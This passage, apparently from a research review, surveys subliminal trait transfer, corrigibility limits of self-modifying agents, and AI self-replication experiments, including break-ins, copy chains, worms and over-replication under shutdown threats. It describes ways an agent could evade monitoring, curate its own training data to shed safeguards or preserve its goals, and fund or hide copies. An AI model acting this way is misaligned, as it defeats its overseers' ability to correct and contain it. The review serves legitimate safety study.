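The paper also recommends testing saved earlier versions whenever a new fault turns up, because the fault may have been there all along. It organises other people's findings and doesn't estimate how common any of the six problems is.

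### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Reading the training data may not reveal what a model will learn from it. Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 and called the effect subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the remaining replies. When asked for its favourite animal, the student tended to name the owl.

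Their explanation depends on the teacher and student starting as copies of one network, so that the same weights do the same jobs in both. The instruction about owls slightly alters which numbers the teacher picks, and the easiest way for the student to match those numbers is to change in a similar direction, which also makes it favour owls. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested small models and found that some transfer occurs even between models with different starting weights and training data, though it is usually far weaker. Among runs with clear transfer, the preference typically rose by 35 percentage points between copies of the same model, but by less than one point when the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed.

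The training method matters too. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect vanished when they trained all the weights, and concluded that it was a by-product of LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, corrected this conclusion by tuning the learning rate separately for each size of LoRA. Full training can also transfer a trait, but it needs far more data. After about 26,000 number lists from a teacher model that favoured cats, a student with the smallest LoRA named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. Penalising large changes to the weights also strengthened the effect, so the cause seems to be any constraint that pushes training towards simple solutions.

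More reassuringly, Nief and colleagues also found that the trait often appeared only when the student had the same background instructions as in training. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with those instructions and 13% without them, compared with 9% before training.

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that student models can pick up more worrying traits from a teacher model than a fondness for owls. In one experiment, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game it could not win fairly. Students trained only on lists of numbers from that teacher tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In another experiment, a student partly learned a hidden rule to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. No student showed its teacher's trait as strongly as the teacher did, and the chess and French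 results needed favourable conditions, such as training on the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token as well as the token it chose.

When a model writes its own training data, the teacher and student start from the same weights, which is when traits transfer most strongly. Using LoRA to save memory, as the accounts agent probably would, strengthens the effect further. This could help the model's goals survive retraining, since data it wrote for an unrelated purpose may carry them. A fault could get past a careful filter in the same way. The accountants' corrections are safer in this respect because people wrote them, but the uncorrected parts of the old invoices might still carry traits if an earlier agent that used the same model drafted them.

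### Whether a system could become uncorrectable

If retraining damages a safeguard, the firm may not always be able to train it back in. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) gives a reason for this doubt. It defines the "utility-learning tension" as a mismatch between the standard an agent uses to choose changes to itself and the conditions it needs to keep learning reliably. A change can raise the agent's score now but leave it less able to learn from later data.

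The argument depends on how flexible a learner is. Suppose a learner sorts invoices into right and wrong by their amounts, using a polynomial of degree *d*. With degree 9 it can fit any labelling of ten different amounts, even a random one, so a perfect fit to ten invoices is no evidence that it will classify the eleventh correctly. The VC dimension of a family of rules is the largest number of examples for which it can fit every possible labelling, which here is *d* + 1. An agent that keeps raising *d* because the fit improves will eventually fit every invoice it has seen but be unable to predict new ones reliably.

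Wang and colleagues prove that an agent keeps a general guarantee of learning from limited data if and only if the full set of rules it could reach by changing itself has a VC dimension (a measure of flexibility) below some fixed limit. They assume that the examples are independent and come from a source that never changes, that the error on each example has an upper limit, that the agent changes one part of itself at a time, and that computing time doesn't matter. Their proof that an agent can destroy its own guarantee also assumes that the agent can always become more flexible without fitting its data worse, and that its score rewards flexibility for its own sake.

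They also propose a remedy with two gates. An agent may adopt a change only if the new version stays within a flexibility limit fixed in advance, and if

error(new) ≤ error(old) − (2ε + τ)

on separate test data. Here ε allows for the test data being only a sample, and τ is the smallest improvement worth having. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least τ. If the accounts agent starts with a 10% error rate, could at best reach 4%, and sets τ at one percentage point, it can accept no more than six changes. The guarantee disappears if the agent can rewrite the gates.

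*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), by the same researchers, applies the idea to safety. It calls an agent "teachable" if it can still absorb new human corrections after any series of changes it is allowed to make, and "structurally incorrigible" if corrections no longer have much effect on it. An agent can be structurally incorrigible without resisting anyone. It may have lost the concepts a correction relies on, given corrections less weight in its learning, or adopted a rule that rejects the changes people want, and it could still pass every familiar test.

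This possibility is coherent, but there is little evidence for it so far. In the paper's small artificial experiment, a learner that trained past a set limit gained 0.0044 in accuracy from a batch of corrections, and one that stopped at the limit gained 0.0050. The spread across runs was several times larger than that difference. The theorem is also about worst cases, so losing its guarantee doesn't mean that a model loses the ability to learn. Fine-tuning doesn't enlarge a network, so the flexibility of the accounts agent's model stays finite. With billions of weights, the model is already too flexible for the guarantee to be useful with 50,000 invoices, yet models of that size do learn from such data in practice. The argument is stronger for an agent that can rewrite its learning program or the rule for accepting updates, because it could reduce the influence of corrections directly.

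### Retraining that leaves safeguards stronger

Self-training can also improve safeguards. In *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026), a model trains itself to follow a written specification of how it should behave. The researchers, at Apple and Johns Hopkins University, used Qwen3.6-27B, which is the same size as the accounts agent's model. They adapted the specification from Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

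The model wrote pairs of dilemmas that differ in one important fact, such as whether somebody has authorised an action. It wrote marking criteria for each dilemma and checked them against the specification. It discarded pairs it found too easy, which left 7,137. It then wrote 16 answers to each dilemma, marked them and trained on the best.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harm score when asked to misuse tools | 22.6 | 14.8 |
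| Unethical acts by an email agent facing replacement | 79.1% | 3.8% |
| Responses that pursue power or evade shutdown | 56.6% | 19.7% |
| Correct answers after a user objects | 84.2% | 86.3% |
| Difficult science questions | 85.2% | 82.0% |

The benefits carried over to agents working through many steps, which is impressive because the training consisted only of single questions and answers. The marking scheme mattered a great deal. A version that used reinforcement learning and marked answers only against the specification, without the criteria for each dilemma, raised the harm score to 26.7. The main results come from a single pass, and people supplied the specification, the list of dangers to cover and the whole procedure. SIGMA therefore shows that a model can strengthen its own safeguards when people make that the purpose of the training, but it doesn't show that safeguards survive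 training for something else.

Liu and colleagues report a case in which agents became more resistant to attacks although nobody was trying to make them safer. They let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, where the agents could rewrite the "SOUL" file that holds their core instructions. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten file to agents running on four different models and tried 30 attacks on each, using malicious instructions hidden in web pages. The number of successful attacks fell for all four models, from 1 to 0, 11 to 10, 7 to 4 and 16 to 10.

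Self-modification thus left safety intact or slightly better, but three of the four models were using a file written by an agent running on another model. The attacks covered one kind of danger, and the results for the first two models each differed by one attack. The agents had also been reading a lot about security, since 34 of the site's 100 most popular posts were about safety awareness. A site full of tips for finishing jobs faster might have had the opposite effect. Agents whose original instructions put security first mostly left their file unchanged, which suggests the starting instructions also matter.

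### How a small risk adds up

None of these studies gives a dependable figure for the chance of losing a safeguard in one round of self-training, so the following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose the accounts agent has a 2% chance in each round of losing its check on bank details, and nothing ever restores it. The check is still in place after 20 rounds with probability

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

If the agent had ten such safeguards, each with an independent 2% risk, the probability that it would keep them all would be about 0.02.

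This multiplication assumes that the rounds are independent, so that keeping the check through one round doesn't change the chance of losing it in the next. That chance could instead rise or fall from round to round. The gradual decline in Absolute-Zero suggests that each round may weaken a safeguard and make the next round more dangerous. Or the risk may depend on the agent's data or set-up, so that a few agents lose the check immediately and the rest never do.

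| Assumption | Chance that the check survives 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| 2% risk in every round, independently | 0.67 |
| Risk rises by one point a round, from 2% to 21% | 0.08 |
| 2% of agents lose the check in the first round and the others never do | 0.98 |
| 2% risk, and a test each round catches half the losses | 0.82 |
| 2% risk, and a test each round catches nine in ten | 0.96 |

The last two rows assume that the agent returns to the previous version whenever the test finds a loss, and that a loss the test misses once is never found. If each later round gave the test a fresh nine-in-ten chance of finding the loss, and the firm had kept a good version to restore, the probability that the check is in place after round 20 would be about 0.998. Real tests probably fall between these two cases. A test with no questions about bank details will miss that loss every time.

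### Drift and deliberate change

The calculation treats the loss of a safeguard as an accident, which fits most of the experiments. Absolute-Zero's designers did not want a model that would answer harmful requests, and there is no sign that the model was trying to become one. Accidental drift can still have a consistent direction. If the test rewards speed and ignores bank details, versions that skip the check on those details will keep being selected, even though neither the firm nor the agent set out to remove it.

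Deliberate change differs from drift because the system picks the training data for the effect it will have on itself. An agent trying to get rid of the check on bank details could leave out every old invoice where an accountant had stopped to confirm something. The omission would look like ordinary tidying to anyone who reviewed the data. A fixed 2% risk would be the wrong model because the agent could try again after each failure and favour changes that the test was unlikely to catch. Repeating the same test is a reasonable defence against drift, but to guard against deliberate change the firm also needs data and tests that the agent cannot choose or see.

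A system could also deliberately change itself to protect its goals. SIGMA shows that a model can write training data that moves its behaviour towards a written description, and the description could presumably be of the goals it already has. An agent might mix such examples into each round of training to counteract drift, which would make its goals more likely to survive, whether or not its owner wanted it to keep them. An agent can also replace its goals. Everitt and colleagues warn that the hedonistic agent, which gives itself goals that any outcome satisfies, may end up caring only about its own survival.

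## Copying itself onto other machines and staying there

An agent that cared only about its own survival would have an obvious use for copies of itself. An agent with an ordinary goal, such as processing invoices, might want them too, because a copy of its weight file has exactly the same goals and safeguards, while a retrained version might not. The practical difficulties are finding a machine to run the copy on and keeping it running after people start looking for it.

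Researchers usually split this ability into four parts: getting resources such as money and computing power, obtaining the weights, setting up a working copy, and persisting. Liu and colleagues' definition of setting up a copy requires the agent to reproduce its weights, its application code and the software environment the code runs in, without human supervision. If the accounts agent moved its 54 gigabytes of weights to another server but couldn't start the program that runs them, it would have backed up its weights without setting up a working copy.

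### Early tests, one part at a time

*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) tested the parts of self-copying separately, with 20 families of tasks. In 15 of them, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of completing a task within ten tries. Models could rent computers from cloud companies and copy weights out of weakly protected storage, but they struggled to pass the identity checks that some companies run on new customers and to set up copies that would keep running.

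An agent that does well on each part of a task may still fail the task as a whole. For example, if it completes each of four parts 80% of the time and the failures are independent, it will complete all four only about 41% of the time.

Pan and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, concentrated on whether an agent could set up a copy of itself. In their first trials, in late 2024, an agent built on Meta's Llama 3.1 produced a working copy in 50% of attempts, and one built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 did so in 90%. The agents already had access to the place where the copy would run, so they did not have to break in, pay for anything or hide. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a commentary on the trials, points out that they did not meet METR's threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, although the agents changed their approach when they ran into errors.

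### Breaking in and leaving a working copy

In May 2026, Palisade Research, which also ran the shutdown experiment about models' only copies, tested whether an agent could break into a machine and copy a model onto it. Each trial in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) used a closed network of two simulated machines. The agent worked from the first machine. The second ran a web application with one common type of security flaw, which an intruder could exploit to find login details for the whole machine. The agent received a single prompt to break in, find those details and install a model and its harness on the second machine, and it got no help after that. A trial succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

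| Model that did the work | Weights it copied | Working copies, leaving out refusals | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 0 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 4 of 40 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 3 of 50 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 42 of 127 |
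| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 46 of 82 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 77 of 124 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 0 of 25 | 1 of 26 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 0 of 31 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 11 of 59 |

The figure people usually quote, 81%, is how often Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in installing a copy of an open-weight Qwen model. Claude did not copy itself, because its own weights were on servers it could not reach. The Qwen model succeeded only 19% of the time when it had to do the same job. If the copies had made more copies, they would have succeeded at Qwen's rate, with Qwen's character and only Claude's instructions to guide them. The four Qwen results measure self-replication, while the Claude and GPT results measure how well those models can copy another model.

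The three Claude models hardly differed in their ability to break in. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 trials, but moved the weights onto it in only 8 and had a working copy in 2. Opus 4.5 also gained control every time and moved the weights in 32 of 37 trials, but had a working copy in only 6. Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 of 36 trials, moved the weights in all 35 and had a working copy in 29. The rise in the share of trials that produced a working copy, from 6% to 81%, therefore came almost entirely from better performance at ordinary systems administration, in this case moving about 119 gigabytes of files and getting unreliable software to run. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to make their models better at that work.

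The result for Qwen3.6-27B is probably the more important one. The model has as many weights as the accounts agent's model, anyone can download it, and it runs on a single data-centre chip. It matched GPT-5.4, at least when refusals are excluded. If refusals count as failures, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 27% of its trials and GPT-5.4 in 15%. The samples are small, so GPT-5.4's true success rate without refusals could plausibly be anywhere between 20% and 50%. Still, it is clear enough that newer models are succeeding more often. Qwen3.5-35B never produced a copy, and its successor of the same size did so in 13% of trials.

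Refusals gave uneven protection. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time against the first target, never against the second, and 78% of the time in the third round of tests. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also remove its refusals by fine-tuning.

### Copies that make copies

A replicator's copies must be able to copy themselves in turn. Air and colleagues tested this by saving the state of a machine after a successful break-in and starting the next trial from there, against a new target with a different flaw. Leaving out refusals, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of trials in the second round and 6% in the third. If each copy had only one try, the chance of getting through all three rounds would be

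0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001,

or about one in a thousand. A copy that could move on to another target after failing would do much better.

Air and colleagues then ran a chain of copies across rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave one prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine and did not intervene again. The agent broke into the American machine, installed its weights and harness there, passed on the prompt and started the copy. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the copy there did the same to the Indian one. The researchers stopped the experiment after these three hops, which took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The last copy was working and could have continued.

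The chain was fully automatic, but the researchers had set up an easy route for it. Every machine had a suitable chip, every target had a flaw the agent could exploit, and the next target always appeared under the same name. One success also isn't enough to estimate how often such a chain would succeed.

In some trials, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, instead of copying them from the first machine. Nobody had suggested this, and Opus 4.6 did it most often. A firm that watched for large files leaving its network would miss a copy made this way. The download would appear on the network of the new machine's owner, where it might look like an employee trying out a model.

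### A worm that works out its own attacks

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, and released it on an isolated network. Unlike Palisade's agents, it did not know in advance which machine to attack, and not every target had to be powerful enough to run its model. The WannaCry worm of 2017 encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days, but it could exploit only the one flaw its makers had programmed it to use, and a patch for that flaw had been available for months. The new worm used an open-weight model to examine each machine, plan an attack and try something else if the plan failed.

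The network had 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices, and the researchers had given them vulnerabilities that are common in company networks. They ran the experiment 15 times, leaving the worm alone for seven days each time. On average it identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained a high level of access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest line of copies reached seven generations. (Guan and colleagues say that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network. That appears to be 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 vulnerabilities, since 23.1 machines out of 33 is 70%.)

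Not all twenty copies of the worm included the model's weights, because the worm installed the model only on machines with a suitable graphics chip. On other machines it installed just the software around the model, which sent requests to an infected machine running it. This let the worm spread to devices far too small to run a language model, but those copies could not reason if they lost contact with every machine that ran the weights. An agent built on a rented model has the same weakness. Defenders could disable those copies by shutting down the machines that ran the weights, but they would have to find them all.

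Earlier studies had judged models that fit on one chip too weak for this kind of work. Guan and colleagues suspected that the models could reason well enough but lacked specialised knowledge, so they built a harness that supplied it when needed. The worm also read published advisories and used them to exploit three vulnerabilities that became public in 2026, after the model's training had ended. Adapting in this way, without changing any weights, takes much less computation than retraining on every machine the worm takes over.

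Guan and colleagues withheld many details of how the worm works. They also chose not to give it any means of hiding its traces, so their results don't show how long people looking for the worm would have taken to find it.

### Fifteen television boxes

Chips that can run a capable model quickly are expensive, and their owners tend to monitor them. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) examined whether a replicator could manage without such chips. Zhou and Freeman, who work at Anthropic, found that a model with 9 billion weights could get a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. This matters because a replicator spreading through household devices would keep encountering unfamiliar hardware.

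They also split a 26-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that the boxes cost about $55 each and had 4 gigabytes of memory, so none could have held the model alone. Together they produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a 300-token reply takes about 13 minutes, and an agent that had to write 20,000 tokens to take over its next machine would need more than 14 hours. Because the researchers put the cluster together themselves, the test shows that a model of useful size can run on about $825 worth of television equipment, but not that a model could find 15 boxes and connect them.

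The copying experiment used eight cloud machines behind a firewall, each imitating an Android device. Zhou and Freeman planted a worm on one of them, with instructions to find the others, copy itself and set up a working model on each. Of the open-weight models they tested, only GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole cycle. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes, however, that GLM-5.2 itself ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it. It installed smaller models on the devices and directed the spread from outside, without copying its own weights onto them. Switching off that server would have stopped the spread.

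Small models could carry out many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them all in order. They improved when they could leave notes for later copies about what they had learned. Success at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to a peak of 84% in later ones, though the peak may somewhat overstate how well the method works.

Zhou and Freeman roughly estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, and that small replicators carrying their own weights might be possible soon afterwards. By October no model of 30 billion weights or fewer had completed the cycle in their tests, and as of early December the forecast period has a few weeks left. Qwen3.6-27B did complete a full cycle in Palisade's experiment in May, but on servers with powerful chips and conventional software. Matching GLM-5.2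 would not be enough, because a small replicator would also have to run on the devices it had taken over, perhaps at the speed of the television boxes.

Very small models are still a long way from copying themselves onto other machines and staying there. After reading Anthropic's results, Saxton (2026) put a model with 1 billion weights on a cheap home computer and gave it three rules and a list of three devices it could control (*A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). The model followed the rules but tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist.

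### Soft targets, explicit orders and weak monitoring

Most of the criticism concerns how much help the agents received. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly". In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, he says the research still has value but that the results might look far less alarming in a real company with even a medium level of monitoring. Air and colleagues concede much of this. Their targets had no web application firewalls, no limits on repeated attempts and no intrusion detection, and real applications rarely keep a server's login details where theirs did. They reply that models are getting better at hacking, and that their main contribution concerns what happens after the break-in.

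That reply seems fair. The Claude models got into nearly every target, so the experiment could not have measured how well they would do against harder ones. But it measured whether they could install a working model once inside, which depends little on the quality of a company's firewall. A model needs both abilities to copy itself, though, so a success rate from Palisade's tests can't be applied to a well-defended network.

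Zhou and Freeman made entry even easier by leaving open a port that required no login. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected to this and pointed out that Anthropic's testing software had started the agents and told them to spread. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, "and even then, it failed to demonstrate the headline." Zhou and Freeman had themselves called the results an upper limit on real-world success and written, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." Their title says only that models "may be capable" of replicating, but someone who saw just the headlines could easily have thought that a model had escaped.

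Kurtzer's objection about who starts the copies also applies to many of Palisade's trials, in which the testing software launched each new round, but not to the chain across four countries, in which each copy started the next. Air and colleagues also tried this on their simulated machines, where Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 2 of 32 trials and Qwen3.6-35B in 1 of 16.

All three teams were testing capability, and they told their agents to replicate because otherwise a failure might have meant only that the agent had not tried. The instruction is a limitation only if the question is what models would do by themselves, since a criminal who wanted an AI worm would give the same instruction.

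Other critics doubt that a large model could move around unnoticed. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* say that sending hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. Air and colleagues accept that large transfers, busy chips and new software are all detectable in principle. But they point out that companies which use AI produce the same signs every day, and that the agents in their tests moved and configured the files differently from one trial to the next. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while the median time for a company to detect an intruder was 10 days, according to a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant. That median covers all sorts of intruders, including quiet ones who copy a few documents, so a program that fills a disk with 119 gigabytes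 and keeps an expensive chip busy might be detected sooner. But it would need only an hour or so to make its first copy.

### When copying spreads and when it dies out

A population of copies grows only if each copy sets up, on average, more than one lasting successor before somebody removes it or it breaks down. If *R* is that average, 8 copies become

8 × *R*ⁿ

after *n* generations. With *R* at 0.8, the tenth generation would contain less than one copy on average, and the whole line would amount to only 40 copies, counting the original 8. With *R* at 1.2, the tenth generation would contain about 50 and the line would still be growing.

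*R* is roughly the number of suitable targets a copy finds, multiplied by its chance of success with each and by the chance that the new copy lasts. For *R* to reach 1, a model that succeeds a third of the time, as Qwen3.6-27B did, must find at least three targets as weak as Palisade's. At the 6% that Qwen3.5-122B managed in the third round, it must find about 16. An attempt takes an hour or less, so a copy that survived for a day would have time to attack that many. But Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that are reachable, are vulnerable and have enough graphics memory. They did not test whether an agent could find such servers.

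How fast a growing population spreads depends on how long it takes to double. If that time is *T*, 8 copies become

8 × 2^(*t*/*T*)

after time *t*. Zhou and Freeman expect that a replicator on small devices would take days to double. If it took three days, the population would double ten times in 30 days, and 8 copies would become 8,192. Guan and colleagues' worm went from one machine to about 21 in a week, equivalent to doubling every 1.6 days, though it presumably slowed down as it ran out of vulnerable machines. If every copy made another each hour and never failed, 8 copies would become more than 32,000 in 12 hours. That is only a theoretical limit, because such a population would soon run out of servers to infect.

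Defenders can stop the growth without removing every copy at once. A population that doubles every three days grows by about 26% a day, so removing 21% of the copies each day would keep it level.

| Share of copies removed each day | Average number after 30 days, starting from 8 |
|---|---|
| None | 8,192 |
| 10% | About 350 |
| 20% | About 10 |
| 30% | Fewer than 1 |

Finding 20% of the copies each day instead of 10% makes a striking difference, but it could be very hard if the copies were on machines in other people's homes. The table is also based on the assumption that every copy is equally easy to find. In practice, defenders would find the conspicuous copies first, and those left on neglected machines would be harder to remove.

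Luck matters while the population is small. Suppose that *R* is 1.5, and that copies reproduce and disappear at steady rates. A line that begins with a single copy then has a two in three chance of dying out, even though such lines grow on average, because the first copy may disappear before it has reproduced. If the line begins with eight independent copies, the chance that they all die out is

(1/1.5)⁸ ≈ 0.04.

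Removing a replicator in its first few days is therefore worth far more than removing the same number of copies a month later.

### What a loose copy would live on

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR, the organisation behind the term "autonomous replication and adaptation", describes a sequence in which AI agents escape human control, earn money, use it to get more computing power and hide from the authorities. The agents would need income because a copy running on a rented machine has to pay for it every hour.

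Renting hardware to run a small model costs little. Air and colleagues put the price of an A100, a data-centre chip that can run Qwen3.6-27B, at $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. Qwen3.5-122B needs two H100s, which together cost $120 to $192 a day. A competent agent might earn that much from freelance programming or, as METR suggests, from email fraud against businesses. One commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* argues that fraud and theft are a small part of the economy compared with honest trade, so most self-replicating agents might be ones people are happy to do business with.

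A replicator would be at a disadvantage in honest work. Companies selling the same open-weight model could run it more cheaply because they serve many customers from each chip. They would also have bank accounts and no need to hide. The replicator would have to pass the sort of identity checks that models failed in *RepliBench*, or find a person willing to pass them for it. If it could not compete on price, it would have to earn money in ways that law-abiding companies would not, or stop paying for its machines.

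Stealing computing power, as Guan and colleagues' worm did, removes the need for an income and an identity, but it gives the owner of every infected machine a reason to get rid of the program. Someone whose television has become very slow may reset it without ever learning why it slowed down. Each attack on a new machine is also another chance to be noticed, so spreading makes it harder for the program to last. A criminal's worm has to spread to be useful, but an accounts agent that needed only a spare copy would do better to find one quiet machine and leave the others alone.

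Concealment is the least tested part of the ability. Palisade stopped its chain after three hops, and the Toronto-led team that built the adaptive worm deliberately left out any means of hiding. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR thinks authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden clusters of rogue agents. Even so, METR gave setting a specific test threshold for this danger lower priority than measuring more basic abilities, such as adapting to new situations and working without help. A replicator would need those abilities, and they matter for other dangers too.

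### Large models need a data centre, and small ones need no escape

The most capable models would be the hardest to run outside a data centre. Nolan reports that some are thought to have more than 5 trillion weights. At two bytes each, 5 trillion weights take up 10 terabytes, which would take 22 hours to send over a connection of one gigabit a second. Holding them in memory would take at least 125 H100s, which would together cost $7,500 to $12,000 a day to rent. Few places in the world have that many chips to spare, and their owners know how valuable they are. Compressing the weights would reduce all these figures, but not enough for the model to run on a home computer. Before any of this, the model would have to get its weights out of its developer's control.

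By contrast, the weights of a 27-billion-parameter model would transfer over the same connection in about seven minutes, and the model would run on one chip. The critics' point about suspicious traffic is therefore strong for a model like Claude Mythos Preview but rather weak for Qwen3.6-27B.

A model too large to copy itself easily could instead set up a smaller one, much as Opus 4.6 installed Qwen. Air and colleagues mention this possibility and also distillation, which is training a small model to imitate a large one. The smaller model would be less capable and less certain to pursue the large model's goals. Another company's model would receive those goals only through its instructions and notes, and might pursue them badly or drop them. Distillation might preserve more of the original's character, but it is a form of retraining, so it brings back the uncertainty that exact copying avoids.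 Leaving a data centre in this way could therefore be a poor choice for a model trying to preserve its own goals.

This choice doesn't arise for an open-weight model, because its weights are already on public websites. The second of the four parts is therefore complete before the agent starts. Someone could also start the replication deliberately by downloading a model, removing its refusals, giving it a harness and telling it to spread. That person would have made the decision that the full claim attributes to the AI, but might be no better able than anyone else to recall the copies once they were spreading. Experts quoted by Live Science consider human attackers a more immediate worry than AI systems acting alone.

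An agent that had retrained itself would also have to copy the changes to its weights, because no public website would have them. If the accounts agent had used LoRA, these changes would normally fit in a file of less than a gigabyte. It could download the original model on the new machine and add the changes there, along with its instructions and notes about suppliers. If it had retrained every weight, it would have to transfer all 54 gigabytes.

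## Do AI systems try this without being told to?

Researchers told the agents in the break-in experiments to install copies, so the results provide little evidence of whether agents would do so without being told to. The exceptions are cases where a model refused, as Qwen3.5-122B often did. Better evidence comes from agents whose task would go better with extra copies, agents given conflicting instructions, and agents given no task.

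Such tests can miss a rare tendency. If agents tried to copy themselves once in a million tasks, a researcher who ran 1,000 trials would almost certainly see no attempts. A company whose agents carried out ten million tasks a day would have about ten attempts a day.

### Jobs that extra copies would help with

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on realistic operating tasks without mentioning copying in the instructions. Three models count twice because the researchers ran them with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each agent was a service running on Kubernetes, software that keeps copies of a program going across a group of machines. In the first task, requests piled up and the agent had to bring its response time back to a healthy level, for which three running copies were enough. In the second, an automatic process kept shutting down the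 agent's copies to free resources, and the agent had to keep its service available.

Zhang and colleagues count replication as uncontrolled when an agent makes more copies than the task needs. Their main measure is

overuse rate = trials with too many copies / all trials.

Each model had ten trials at each task. These are some of the results:

| Model | Trials with too many copies, heavy load | Trials with too many copies, copies being shut down |
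|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10 | 0 |
| QwQ-32B | 10 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 |

People quote the finding that over half of the agents showed "a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication". That fits the number of models that made too many copies at least once, which was 14 of 21 in the first task and 11 of 21 in the second. Only seven models in the first task and eight in the second did so in at least half of their trials.

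The first task probably should not count. Kubernetes is designed partly to run more copies of a busy service, and many companies have it add them automatically. The agents had permission to do this, and the copies stayed where their owner could list and delete them. An agent that starts seven copies when three would do is wasting its owner's money, which is a real fault but very different from escaping. Some of the excess also looks like error. Qwen3-8B started too many copies in seven trials without step-by-step reasoning and in five trials with it, when it checked whether its new copies had started working before adding more.

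In the second task, which sounds more sinister, the correct answer was to make copies. An agent succeeded only if it created a new, separate group of at least three copies that the automatic process would leave alone. In one trial, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this, saw that the old group was still shrinking, took that as a sign of failure and created another group. The task also can't show whether agents copied themselves to survive or to keep serving the customers, because the service went down if the agent did. A better test would shut down the agent while something else kept the service running.

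Six of the 21 entries were closed models, which copied only their software and went on using the same remote weights. Those cases fall short of the study's own definition of self-replication, which includes copying the weights. The study's overall risk score has a further problem. It is

risk = *r* × (*o* + *c*)/2,

where *r* is the share of trials in which the agent made any copy, *o* is the overuse rate and *c* is the total number of copies, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent that made exactly one copy and hid it would score close to zero, although it would be much more worrying than one that made ten in plain view.

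The study does show that many models copy themselves without any hint when a task calls for it. The table also suggests that a model's behavior varies with the task. Qwen2.5-72B overshot every time in one task and never in the other, and Claude Sonnet 4 did nearly the reverse.

### Instructions that conflict

Zhang and colleagues repeated the first task with four of the models, adding that the agent was not permitted to consume or interfere with any of the cluster's resources. The agents made copies in 21 of 40 trials, down from 39 without that instruction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped making copies entirely, and o4-mini nearly did. Claude Sonnet 4 still made two copies in every trial, although the paper's text describes the Claude models as complying perfectly.

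The researchers then added the threat that an agent that failed would be shut down and replaced. They conclude that survival pressure can override a restriction, because o4-mini made copies in three trials instead of two. Across all four models, however, the number of trials with copies rose only from 21 to 22. The agents ignored the restriction about as often with the threat as without it, which suggests that the job influenced their behavior more than the threat did.

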